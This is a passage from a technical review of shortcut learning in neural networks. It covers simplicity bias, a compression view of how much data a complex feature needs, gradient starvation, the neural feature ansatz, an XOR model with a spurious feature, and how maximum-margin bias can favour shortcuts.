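The image result is weaker evidence about simplicity than the slab result. Nobody counted the linear pieces needed to separate cars from trucks, so the ranking of digits as simpler rests on an analogy with the slabs. Digits are also bright strokes on a black background, which may make them more available for reasons other than simplicity. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) make a related criticism in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They argue that, without a general definition of a feature, researchers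 had shown the bias only on partly artificial data where the features are easy to name.

The preference for digits also depends on the network's activation function. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used a ten-class version of the paired images and replaced ReLU with activation functions optimised for either the digits or the photographs. With ReLU, accuracy on the photographs alone was no better than chance. Networks with an activation function optimised for photographs used them much more, although with enough training they went back to relying mainly on the digits. The earlier study of random networks also traced the simplicity bias to particular components, including ReLU units, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales a layer's values). With sine or tanh units, random networks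 could compute very complex functions.

### Why networks generalise at all

A modern network can fit its training data in an enormous number of ways, most of them useless on new data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2025) argues that simplicity bias is a large part of why training finds a useful one. The experiments use networks that take seven bits and output yes or no. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. If a network trains on 64 of the inputs, about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit them perfectly. These include every possible pattern of answers to the other 64, so picking one at random would do no better than chance on those inputs.

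To see which functions a network favours before training, Mingard and colleagues drew random weights 100 million times and recorded the function each time. The probability of a function f fell roughly as 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is its complexity, estimated by compression. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had already reported a bias of this type. The newer paper compares it with the number of functions at each level of complexity, which grows as 2^K. The chance of drawing some function of complexity K is the product of the two,

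2^K × 2^(−K) = 1,

up to a constant, so it is about the same for every K. Complex functions are far more numerous, but each is rarer by the same factor.

This balance is sensitive to how fast the probability falls. If a function's probability fell as 2^(−0.8K) instead, the chance of drawing a function of complexity K would grow as 2^(0.2K), and functions of complexity 120 would come up about a million times as often as functions of complexity 20.

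Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias towards simple functions by using tanh units and raising the standard deviation of the starting weights from 1 to 8. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but the network mostly computed complex functions because there are so many of them. After training, it generalised much worse than the original network on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex ones. Fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 also got worse as the starting weights grew.

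Larger starting weights affect both the simplicity of random functions and how training proceeds. But Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks reached without modelling the training steps. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity under random weights by the chance that functions at that level fit the data. The predictions matched the main trends for both networks, which supports their view that the initial bias matters a great deal.

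A counting argument shows why a bias toward simple rules helps. A rule that is wrong in 10% of cases has less than a one-in-a-billion chance (0.9²⁰⁰) of fitting 200 random examples. At most about two million rules can be described in 20 bits or fewer, so it is very unlikely that any of them is this bad and still fits. With descriptions of 100 bits, there could be 10³⁰ rules, and many bad ones would fit by luck.

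The argument covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. Telling stars from moons by their position is also a short rule, so simplicity can protect a network from memorising noise and still lead it to a shortcut. The 2023 version of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* makes a similar distinction in its reply to Shah and colleagues. It accepts that their concern may be real, but treats it as mainly a second-order effect, separate from the question of why large networks generalise at all. The effect may be the larger problem for designers who expect the data to change.

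Simplicity also helps more with some tasks than with others. When Teney and colleagues searched for better activation functions for image classification, they gained little and sometimes found functions similar to ReLU. On many tabular datasets, new activation functions closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees by letting the networks learn sharp changes. They also made training converge about ten times faster on modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. Chang and colleagues found that image models with a stronger simplicity bias did better under distribution shift, while more complex models better withstood direct adversarial attacks. So whether a stronger simplicity bias means more harm from shortcuts depends on whether the intended rule is simpler than the alternatives.

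### How much data a complex feature needs

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this dependence. It considers how to send the training labels, in as few bits as possible, to someone who already has the inputs. One way is to send a model that predicts the labels, then the information needed to correct its predictions. If the model p gives the correct label y a probability p(y|x), the correction takes −log₂ p(y|x) bits. That is one bit for an even guess between two classes and 0.014 bits for a correct prediction made with 99% confidence.

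Let L be the number of bits needed to describe the model and N the number of training examples. The expected total is

L + N·(H + D),

where H is the unavoidable uncertainty about each label given its input, and D is the excess, the average number of extra bits per example that the model's imperfect predictions cost. H is the same for every model, so it does not affect the choice. The best model is the one with the lowest value of

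C = L + N·D.

Suppose model 1 is simpler and model 2 predicts better, so L₁ < L₂ and D₁ > D₂. Their costs are equal when L₁ + N·D₁ = L₂ + N·D₂, which gives the crossover size

N* = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂).

The simpler model gives the shorter total description until the number of examples reaches N*. Beyond that, the better predictor does, because the length it saves across all the examples exceeds the extra length needed to describe the model itself.

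An image task might have three candidate models. A shortcut model uses the background, takes 200 bits to describe, and has an excess of 0.30 bits per example. A robust model uses the animal, takes 2,000 bits, and has an excess of 0.05. A third model identifies each picture's environment, such as a particular camera site, and uses what is typical there. It takes 12,000 bits and has no excess.

| Training examples | Shortcut model | Robust model | Environment-reading model |
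|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 2,050 | 12,000 |
| 7,200 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 12,000 |
| 50,000 | 15,200 | 4,500 | 12,000 |
| 200,000 | 60,200 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,200 | 52,000 | 12,000 |

The robust model's total falls below the shortcut's at (2,000 − 200)/(0.30 − 0.05) = 7,200 examples. The environment-reading model's total falls below the robust model's at (12,000 − 2,000)/0.05 = 200,000 examples. Between these sizes, the robust model has the lowest total. More data therefore first removes one shortcut and later introduces another, which may fail in a new environment.

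The robust model may also never be the best of the three, whatever the number of examples. If its excess were 0.28 instead of 0.05, it would overtake the shortcut only at 90,000 examples. By then the environment-reading model would be ahead of both, since it passes the shortcut at about 39,000.

The formula can also be applied to the background shortcut in Waterbirds. A background with a predictivity of 95% leaves an uncertainty of −0.95·log₂ 0.95 − 0.05·log₂ 0.05 = 0.286 bits per label, or about 1,370 bits over 4,795 images. If a model that recognises the birds takes more than that many extra bits to describe, using the background gives the shorter total description. Raising the minority share from 5% to 20% raises the uncertainty to 0.722 bits per label, so the bird model needs only about 40% as many images to overtake the background.

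If two models predict equally well, D₁ − D₂ is zero, and adding data never makes the more complex one preferable. This is true of the stars and moons, and of the slabs when the linear coordinate predicts perfectly.

### The test with coloured digits

To test the theory on networks, Marty and colleagues measured L using prequential coding, in which a network trains on the examples seen so far and then predicts the next ones. Early predictions are poor, so encoding the labels takes many bits. As the network learns, the number of bits per label falls to a final level, and the model's description length is the total number of bits used above that level. A network that guesses between two classes for 200 examples and then predicts perfectly has a description length of 200 bits. Retraining after every example would be too slow, so they retrained only at a series of increasing dataset sizes.

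The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. Each image belonged to one of two environments. In one, low digits were green and high digits red, and in the other the colours were reversed. In some experiments, the last column of pixels also contained a watermark from a set of random patterns belonging to the image's environment. To use the watermarks, a network had to memorise which patterns belonged to which environment.

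One experiment used images without watermarks, 25% from one environment and 75% from the other. Colour alone therefore gave the right label for 75% of the images, while the digit's shape gave it for all of them. The theory predicts that networks will use colour when data are scarce and shape when data are plentiful, and the trained networks did so.

A second experiment made the two environments equally common, so colour alone carried no information about the label. It also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited a network using only the digit's shape to 85% accuracy. The colours followed the recorded labels, including the flipped ones, so a network that identified the environment from its 50 watermarks could predict the recorded label from the colour. Networks relied on shape when trained on moderate amounts of data, but switched to the watermarks and colour when given more. Here the watermarks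 and colour together predicted the training labels better than shape did, and limiting the data kept networks on the intended feature.

Marty and colleagues then varied the settings and compared the predicted crossover sizes with the sizes at which reliance actually changed. The correlation was 0.976. The predicted sizes were also close to the observed ones, which a high correlation alone doesn't guarantee, since it could occur even if every prediction were wrong by the same factor. Making colour less predictive made the switch to shape happen earlier, and adding watermark patterns delayed the switch to watermarks.

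The theory assumes that candidate models share no features, so its best model drops one feature entirely when it adopts another. The networks instead switched gradually and used a mixture of features around the crossover. Real tasks often have many partly predictive features, and a mixture of them may give the shortest description at every dataset size. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers, because measuring description length requires a lot of retraining.

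The effect of pretraining also fits the theory, since a network that already recognises digits or birds needs fewer bits to learn a rule based on them. This agrees with the earlier result that pretraining on ImageNet made the difference between cats and dogs more available than their colour.

### Simple, or only quick to learn

By this measure, a simple model is one that a network learns from few examples. If "simple" only means "quickly learned", the claim that networks learn simple features first is true by definition, so it explains nothing. The same objection applies to any account that calls a feature simple because a network uses it.

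Marty and colleagues avoid this circularity by measuring the costs on separate datasets before they make a prediction. For each candidate model, they shuffle the features that model does not use, so the network has to learn from the rest. These measurements do not show what the network will do when all the features are available, so the prediction for the combined data could have been wrong. The correlation of 0.976 is evidence that it was accurate.

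The reply supports the prediction but does not explain why a network needs fewer examples to learn a colour than a shape. Frequency, degree and the number of linear pieces could explain this, since they can be calculated without training a network, but each has exceptions and none has been tested on all the kinds of feature that are called "simple".

Any measure of simplicity may have to take the learner into account. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss pseudorandom generators, short programs whose output looks random to anyone who has limited computing time and lacks the secret starting value. The output is simple by program length, but no practical network could learn to predict it. Finzi and colleagues therefore define the learnable structure in data relative to a learner with limited computation. As a quick estimate, they use the area under the loss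 curve above the final loss, which is essentially the quantity that Marty and colleagues use for description length.

Measuring each feature separately also assumes that a feature is as hard to learn alongside other features as it is alone. The noisy slab data could test this assumption. The linear coordinate leaves one bit of uncertainty in 10% of the examples, or an average of 0.1 bits per example. An ideal compressor would therefore switch to the slabs once the number of examples exceeded ten times the slabs' extra description length in bits. Shah and colleagues had enough examples for a network to learn the slabs on their own, but possibly too few to make the switch worthwhile. If networks still ignored the slabs with far more examples than the predicted crossover, that would mean the linear coordinate was making the slabs harder to learn.

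## How a feature learned early holds back the others

The networks in the noisy slab experiment had a reason to learn the slabs, since the linear coordinate left a tenth of the examples undecided. One explanation for their failure is that learning the linear coordinate removed most of the training signal for the slabs. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−γ)), depends on an example's margin γ = y·f(x), which is positive when the answer is right and grows with the network's confidence. In a gradient step, each example pulls on the weights with strength

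1 / (1 + exp(γ)).

The factor that scales an example's gradient is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. It is the same for every feature, whichever feature produced the margin. An example that the linear coordinate already classifies with a margin of 5 therefore contributes about 1/75 as much to learning the slabs as it did at the start.

In the slab data, the linear coordinate can classify 90% of the examples this confidently. Only the ambiguous 10% keep their original strength, so the total signal for the slabs falls to about a tenth. The networks then memorised most of the ambiguous examples, which would have removed much of the remaining signal.

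### What a learned shortcut leaves for the core feature

The two-weight bird classifier makes the effect easy to calculate. Let the score be w₁·(shape) + w₂·, and let m be the minority share. Majority examples have margin w₁ + w₂ and minority examples have margin w₁ − w₂. With very small gradient steps, the weights grow at the rates

shape: (1 − m)/(1 + exp(w₁ + w₂)) + m/(1 + exp(w₁ − w₂)),

background: (1 − m)/(1 + exp(w₁ + w₂)) − m/(1 + exp(w₁ − w₂)).

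Suppose the background is so much more available than the shape that the network learns it while w₁ is still near zero. The background's weight stops growing when the two terms in its gradient cancel, at w₂ = log((1 − m)/m). For a minority share of 5%, this is 2.94, which gives 95% confidence in the background's answer. The gradient on each weight then has size 0.05 for a majority example and 0.95 for a minority example. The shape's weight grows at the rate 2m(1 − m) = 0.095, compared with 0.5 at the start of training, and half of the 0.095 comes from the 5% of images in the minority groups.

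The ratio of the two rates is 4m(1 − m), or 0.19 here. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derived the same factor for a network in which one part has learned the shortcut as well as possible and the rest has learned almost nothing. The factor is 0.04 at a minority share of 1% and reaches zero only when the shortcut is perfect.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect gradient starvation and proved a bound for a simple case. Every example of one class contains feature 1, and a fraction q of them also contain feature 2. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one identifies the class. All the examples in the class increase the weight on feature 1, but only a fraction q increase the weight on feature 2, and those examples have the largest margins because they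 contain both features. Under strong assumptions about the data and the starting weights, the weight on feature 2 therefore grows at most q times as fast as the weight on feature 1.

Suppose training stops when the network's confidence reaches 99.99% on examples that contain only feature 1. The log-odds for those examples are log(9,999) = 9.21. If q is 0.1, the log-odds for an example that contains only feature 2 are at most 0.92, so the network's confidence on that example is at most 72%.

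Much of this gap comes from frequency alone. If each example's contribution to the gradient stayed constant, feature 2 would still grow only q times as fast as feature 1. Starvation pushes the ratio below q. Further training also does little to close the gap, because the examples that contain feature 2 contribute less and less to the gradient.

The same group tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs by brightening all the dogs and darkening all the cats. A network trained on these images scored 100% on test images altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones. The result is consistent with starvation but weak evidence for it, because brightness predicted the label perfectly and was probably far easier to extract than the shape of an animal.

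In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) define this idea formally. They split what a very wide network with a fixed kernel learns into separate directions, much like the eigenvectors described earlier. Each direction has a strength s² and a response z, which measures how much the trained network uses it. Feature i starves feature j if increasing the strength of i lowers the final response to j. They prove that when two features are slightly coupled and have unequal strength, the stronger starves the weaker. The proof assumes the logistic loss and a small penalty on the weights, and it approximates the training equations.

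This kind of starvation cannot happen under the squared loss. With that loss and a penalty of strength λ on the weights, the final response to feature j is proportional to s_j²/(s_j² + λ), which does not depend on the strength of any other feature. The independent decay in the fixed-kernel account therefore depends on the squared loss as well as on the fixed kernel.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated the effect with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the crescents slightly so that a straight line could just pass between them. The network now relied mostly on the horizontal coordinate, although this left its boundary very close to many of the points. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser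 each failed to restore the curved boundary.

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large scores instead of large weights. The loss on each example is then lowest at a particular margin and rises if the margin grows beyond it. In the two-weight classifier, the majority margin w₁ + w₂ and the minority margin w₁ − w₂ can both equal this value only if the background's weight w₂ is zero.

On a version of the coloured-digit task, the penalty raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% on test images where the colours mostly pointed to the wrong label. The penalised network had still learned the colours. When the experimenters removed the digits from the coloured images, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. In a hair-colour task where few of the blond people were men, a variant of the penalty with four tuned settings raised worst-group accuracy from 40% to 83%.

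The digit result is not a clean test of starvation. In the training data, colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time, while the digit's shape matched it only 75% of the time because the dataset's designers flipped a quarter of the labels. A classifier that used both features optimally would have followed the colour whenever the two disagreed. The penalised network mostly followed the shape, so the penalty must have done more than restore a feature that the network failed to learn. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned the methods using the test environment, which they acknowledge is not possible in general.

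Both papers suggest that starvation, like simplicity bias, may help networks generalise to data similar to their training data, because it can stop them from learning quirks of individual examples.

### Why an early lead grows

So far the shortcut holds back other features only by using up the gradient. When the kernel can change, a feature that is ahead also grows faster. Tachet des Combes and colleagues worked out the learning curve for a network with N layers of weights under restrictive starting conditions. For an input of length 1, the score u grows at the rate

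du/dt = N·u^(2 − 2/N) / (1 + exp(u)).

With one layer, the numerator is 1, so growth does not depend on how much the network has already learned, except through the shrinking gradient. With two layers, the numerator is 2u, and early growth is exponential because the hidden weight grows faster when the output weight is larger, and vice versa.

Exponential growth turns small advantages into large ones. Suppose the weights on two features start at 0.01 and one has twice the growth rate of the other. By the time the faster weight reaches 1, it has grown by a factor of 100 and the slower one by a factor of 10, to 0.1. If both had grown linearly from zero, the slower one would have reached 0.5. The gap is larger when the weights start smaller. If they started at 0.0001, the slower one would be at only 0.01.

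Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a general description of this feedback, the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an assumed form for a solution). Let W be a layer's table of weights, and let g be the list of derivatives of the network's score with respect to that layer's inputs. The ansatz is that, in a trained network,

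WᵀW is proportional to the average of g·gᵀ over the training examples.

In the first layer of an image classifier, each pixel has one diagonal entry on each side of the ansatz. The left entry is the sum of the squared weights attached to the pixel, and the right entry is the average squared sensitivity of the score to the pixel. Under the ansatz, then, the pixels that most influence the output have the largest weights. Larger weights amplify a feature for the layers above, as the factor α did in the two-feature dataset, but here training itself further amplifies the features already in use.

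The experimental support is broad. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks on 121 tabular datasets, subtracted the starting weights, and found a median correlation above 0.85 between the two sides. For the first layer of several face classifiers, the correlation was above 0.97. One network, trained to detect lipstick, had its largest first-layer weights around the eyes. Giving all the test faces the same person's lips lowered its accuracy of 90.79% by 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22.

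Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove the ansatz only for training on a single example, for a single gradient step, and for some restricted linear networks, in each case with the trained layer starting at zero. Their theorem for deep ReLU networks averages over random weights in the later layers. It holds for any first layer, trained or not, so it does not show that training produces the match.

*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves a version of the ansatz for linear networks of any depth L. If adjacent layers start out suitably balanced, WᵀW for the first layer equals the average of g·gᵀ raised to the power 1/L throughout training. If they do not, weight decay makes the difference shrink exponentially. For nonlinear networks, the paper gives a counterexample with two inputs, whose target is the sum of the positive parts of x₁ and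 x₂. A network with two ReLU units can compute this target exactly by using one unit for each input. WᵀW then has zeros off the diagonal, but the average of g·gᵀ does not, because both inputs are positive in a quarter of the examples, so no power of one matrix is proportional to the other.

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, explain why the two sides tend to match early in training. The first weight changes affect both sides through nearly the same combination of inputs, errors and gradients, but the right-hand side has an extra factor of a kernel matrix. They prove that the correlation between these first changes approaches 1 for data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and an infinitely wide network, though the proof covers only the start of training. They also construct data for which the correlation is low then. In trained fully connected,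 convolutional and attention layers, they find correlations that are usually high but below 1.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, call the ansatz an "educated guess" and replace it with an identity that must hold when training with weight decay λ has converged. If h is the input to the layer and ℓ is the loss on an example,

WᵀW = −(1/λ) × the average of (∂ℓ/∂h)·hᵀ.

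They also constructed cases where the original ansatz is nearly uncorrelated with the actual weights while this identity still holds. With the logistic loss, the derivative ∂ℓ/∂h includes the factor 1/(1 + exp(γ)), so examples that the network classifies with large margins add little to the final weights, just as they add little to each gradient step.

The ansatz describes how training strengthens features that already affect the output, so it can't be used to predict which feature a network learns first. In another experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, the network learned the shortcut late. They added a small star to the corner of 500 airplane images and 53 truck images, using a different colour for each class. The network soon fitted nearly all the training images without relying on the star, and scored about 80% on test images. With further training, its weights shifted to the star,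 and test accuracy rose to 99.38% because the test images had the same stars.

### An XOR target with a linear shortcut

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar study this competition in a network where both layers train normally and the kernel is not fixed. Each input has d bits, written as +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two bits differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). The third bit is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in all but a minority share m of the examples. The remaining bits are random. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and trains on fresh examples at every step, so it cannot memorise them.

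Each of the first two bits agrees with the label exactly half the time, so neither is informative on its own. The product of the third bit and the label averages 1 − 2m. A gradient step from small random weights therefore gets a strong signal from the third bit, which is the shortcut. The signal for XOR depends on how much a hidden unit already combines the first two bits, which is only a little at this stage.

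Training begins with a very short phase in which the signs of two weights in each hidden unit come to match. A hidden unit contributes a·max(0, w·x) to the score, so it uses the shortcut correctly only if its output weight a has the same sign as w₃, its weight on the third bit. The signs differ at first in about half the units. Gradient steps push w₃ towards the sign of a, and because w₃ starts very small, it soon crosses zero in those units. With a learning rate η, this takes on the order of √(log d / d)/η steps.

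The shortcut then grows exponentially. If each unit's weights have an initial size θ, each step increases |w₃| by roughly η·(|w₃| + θ). The weights' component in the XOR direction also grows in proportion to its own size, but its constant term is smaller by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 10,000 bits, that is about 100. Nothing suppresses XOR yet, but it starts far behind. After about log(log d)/η steps, the sign of the third bit determines almost every prediction.

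Suppression starts in the last and longest phase. The network now gives majority examples a margin of about +γ̄ and minority examples a margin of about −γ̄, where γ̄ is half the average of w₃² over the hidden units. As γ̄ grows, the majority examples contribute less to the gradient, and the shortcut grows more slowly. The growth of the XOR part is multiplied by exp(−γ̄), so it slows further as the shortcut gets larger.

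The theorem covers about log(d)/η training steps, or slightly fewer if the starting weights are not too small. Margalit Glasgow had already proved that log(d)/η steps are enough for a network like this to learn XOR when there is no shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that with the shortcut, accuracy after these steps approaches 100% on majority examples and 0% on minority examples as d grows. Their result requires a small learning rate, small starting weights, large batches and a minority share that shrinks faster than 1/log(d).

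Only the last phase needs the condition on the minority share, m. As in the two-weight classifier, the shortcut stops growing when its margin reaches log((1 − m)/m). The proof works only if the margin keeps rising until it is about log(log d), so 1/m has to be larger than log(d). This condition concerns how m changes as d grows, so the value of 1/log(d) at a particular size, such as 0.07 for a million bits, is not a cut-off for m.

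When the minority share stays constant, the shortcut stops growing too early for the proof to work. In simulations with 100 bits and a large enough minority share, the shortcut's weights grew and then shrank. Several hidden units learned XOR around step 500, while others kept the shortcut.

### How long the core feature takes to catch up

LaBonte and Muthukumar also give an idealised model of one hidden unit that estimates the delay. The shortcut starts at its equilibrium, where the unit's squared weight on it is G = log((1 − m)/m). The XOR part starts at a small value s₀ and then grows exponentially at the rate

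R = 2m(1 − m)·G.

The factor 2m(1 − m) is the same as in the two-weight classifier, and G appears because the output weight speeds up the growth of the hidden weights. The XOR part catches up with the shortcut at the time

τ = log(√G / s₀) / R.

The unit gets minority examples wrong until then. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and the following values are for s₀ = 0.01.

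| Minority share | Shortcut margin at equilibrium, G | XOR growth rate, R | Crossing time, τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.396 | 12.6 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 0.280 | 18.4 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.091 | 59.0 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.014 | 404 |

At a learning rate of 0.05, the delay is about 250 steps for a minority share of 0.1 and about 1,180 steps for a share of 0.01. Most of the increase comes from the lower growth rate, since the distance to cover hardly changes. The formula ignores how the growing XOR part affects the margins, but this effect matters only near the crossing. It also describes a single unit, whereas the simulated networks divided the two features among different units.

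Qiu and colleagues measured similar delays with more complex features. In their main experiments, the core feature and the shortcut are both parities, or both staircase functions, of separate groups of bits. A staircase function is based on the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …. Learning each term makes the next one easier to learn. The number of bits in each group sets the feature's complexity. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on fresh examples and recorded how long it took to learn the core feature almost completely.

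Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays, but even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature slowed the network noticeably. As the correlation grew stronger, the delay changed little up to a certain level, then rose sharply. The factor 4m(1 − m), where m is the minority share, accounts for part of this pattern. It falls only from 1 to 0.75 as m drops from 0.5 to 0.25, but from 0.19 to 0.04 as m drops from 0.05 to 0.01. A simpler shortcut also reaches its equilibrium sooner, so the network learns the core feature at the reduced rate for more of its training.

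With parities, the network learned the shortcut first and then the core feature. With staircases, it learned parts of both at the same time, which is a problem for repairs that use an early network to find the minority examples. In both cases, the hidden units split into two largely separate groups, one for each feature, which helps explain why retraining only the last layer can reduce reliance on the shortcut.

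Qiu and colleagues suggest a reason why units that have learned the shortcut do not switch to the core feature. If a unit's weights on the shortcut bits are large enough, those bits alone decide whether the unit is active. Among the examples that activate it, no single bit of a core parity is correlated with the label, so the average gradient for the unit's weight on each of these bits is zero. The core feature therefore has to develop in other units, and a small network may have too few left.

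The shortcut also stayed in the network after the core feature had taken over, at least when the minority share was low. With a minority share of about 0.4, the network gradually forgot it. Suppose the core feature contributes γ_c to every margin, while the shortcut adds γ_s to majority margins and subtracts it from minority margins. The average loss is then

(1 − m)·log(1 + exp(−γ_c − γ_s)) + m·log(1 + exp(−γ_c + γ_s)).

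When γ_c is zero, the best value of γ_s is log((1 − m)/m). Setting the derivative to zero shows that as γ_c grows without limit, this value falls to ½·log((1 − m)/m), half of where it started, and not to zero as Qiu and colleagues write. For a minority share m of 0.1, it falls from 2.20 to 1.10. For a share of 0.4, it starts at only 0.41. The loss is therefore lowest when the network keeps a weakened shortcut, even if it classifies every example correctly by its core feature.

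Qiu and colleagues also report that their network eventually learned the core feature perfectly when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time. This is compatible with the theorem of LaBonte and Muthukumar, in which accuracy on minority examples tends to zero, because the theorem covers a limited number of training steps and a minority share that shrinks as the inputs get longer. The experiment kept the share at 1% and let training continue. At that share, the gradient for the core feature is still about 4% of its normal size, so the network keeps learning it, but slowly.

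The crossing-time formula suggests why the two results are consistent. The initial XOR part of a unit's weights shrinks roughly as 1/√d, so for a constant minority share the crossing time grows in proportion to log(d), like the training period in the theorem. If the share shrinks faster than 1/log(d), the growth rate R also falls towards zero, and the crossing time exceeds that period once d is large enough. The theorem therefore does not rule out that a network with a constant minority share would learn the core feature if trained for longer.

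Both results also assume unlimited fresh examples, but the Waterbirds training set has only about 240 minority images. Once a network has learned the background, those images provide half of the remaining gradient for the shape of the bird, and a network that memorises them loses that half. This may partly explain why the network that fitted every Waterbirds training image still misclassified 40% of the test images in its worst group. Qiu and colleagues found that on datasets of limited size, learning the core feature more slowly led to worse overall performance.

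## Which of many perfect fits the optimiser reaches

Learning the core feature late does not determine where training ends. A large network can fit every Waterbirds image, with training loss close to zero, in many ways. For example, it can use the bird, or it can use the background and memorise quirks of the photographs where the background misleads. Implicit bias is a training procedure's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, without a term added to the loss to favour them.

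### Why the logistic loss leads to a large margin

Data are linearly separable if some weighted sum of the inputs has the right sign for every example. Doubling all the weights in such a sum leaves the predictions unchanged, but it doubles the margins and lowers the logistic loss. The loss therefore has no minimum, and gradient descent makes the weights grow without bound. Only their direction can converge, and that direction determines the predictions.

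1. Once its margin γ_i is large, example i pulls the weights along y_i·x_i with a strength of about exp(−γ_i).
2. Let R be the length of the weight vector and μ_i the margin of example i per unit of length, so that γ_i = R·μ_i. An example with μ = 0.5 pulls exp(0.5R) times as hard as one with μ = 1. The ratio is 12 at a length of 5 and about 22,000 at a length of 20.
3. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins therefore do nearly all the pulling, and they pull in directions that raise those margins.
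4. The direction settles when the weights are a sum of y_i·x_i over these closest examples, with positive coefficients. This is the condition for the maximum-margin classifier, which has the largest possible smallest margin for its length. It is also the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved this for gradient descent in 2018, and later proofs cover Adam and RMSProp, two common optimisers that rescale the step for each weight. Convergence is slow because the loss falls roughly as one over the number of steps, while the length of the weight vector grows as the logarithm of the number of steps. Reducing the loss from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ takes about a thousand times as many steps but only doubles the length. The effect of early training on the weights therefore fades very slowly.

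### How a shortcut can give the larger margin

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that preferring the largest margin can mean favouring a shortcut, even when the core feature alone would drive the loss to zero.

A small linear classifier of birds shows how. The bird's shape is +1 or −1 and always matches the label. The background is +10 or −10 and matches the label in every image except five minority examples. Each of these five also has an accidental detail, such as a scratch on the photograph, with its own input that is 10 for that image and 0 for all the others.

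A classifier that uses only the shape needs a weight of 1 to give every example a margin of 1, so its weight vector has a squared length of 1. Another classifier can put a weight of 0.1 on the background, which gives the majority examples a margin of 1 and the minority examples a margin of −1. A weight of size 0.2 on each scratch then adds 2 to the minority margins, bringing them to 1. The squared length of this classifier's weight vector is 0.1² + 5 × 0.2² = 0.21. When the two weight vectors are scaled to equal length, the classifier that uses the background and memorises the scratches has more than twice the margin of the one that uses the shape.

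The maximum-margin classifier mixes the two. Let a be the background's contribution to a majority margin and k the number of minority examples. The shape then contributes 1 − a, and each scratch has to contribute 2a. The squared length is

(a/10)² + (1 − a)² + k·(2a/10)²,

which is smallest at a = 1/(1 + 0.01 + 0.04k).

| Minority examples | Background's contribution | Shape's contribution | Margin of a new minority example |
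|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.17 | −0.65 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | +0.34 |

Every training example has a margin of 1 in all five cases. A new minority example has none of the memorised scratches, so the classifier gets it wrong whenever the background contributes more than the shape. This happens when the training set has up to 24 minority examples.

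The formula does not include the number of majority examples, so adding ten thousand more would change nothing. Counting each minority example ten times in the loss would also change nothing. Puli and colleagues likewise point out that reweighting in general leaves the maximum-margin classifier unchanged. Discarding majority examples can change the classifier in their data, where every example has its own noise, but a smaller training set is also easier to overfit.

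### The theorem and the experiment

In Puli and colleagues' data, the shortcut is ±10 and agrees with the label in 90% of the examples, and the core feature is ±1 and always agrees. Each example also has 298 random numbers that carry no information about the label and work like the scratches. If the weights on this noise are a sum of the minority examples' noise, each minority margin rises in proportion to d, the number of inputs per example, while the majority margins change only by about √d in either direction.

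In the theorem, k of the n training examples are in the minority. With high probability, the shortcut contributes more than the core feature to the maximum-margin classifier if k is below n/10, d is at least a constant times k·log(3n), and the amplification of the shortcut exceeds a constant times √(d/k). The theorem applies even to models with fewer weights than training examples, so the problem can occur without an excess of weights.

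In the experiment, a linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% training accuracy and a training loss of about 10⁻⁹. It scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It classified about 90% of new majority examples correctly, and about 30% of new minority examples.

The maximum margin cannot be the whole explanation for that result. A short calculation shows why.

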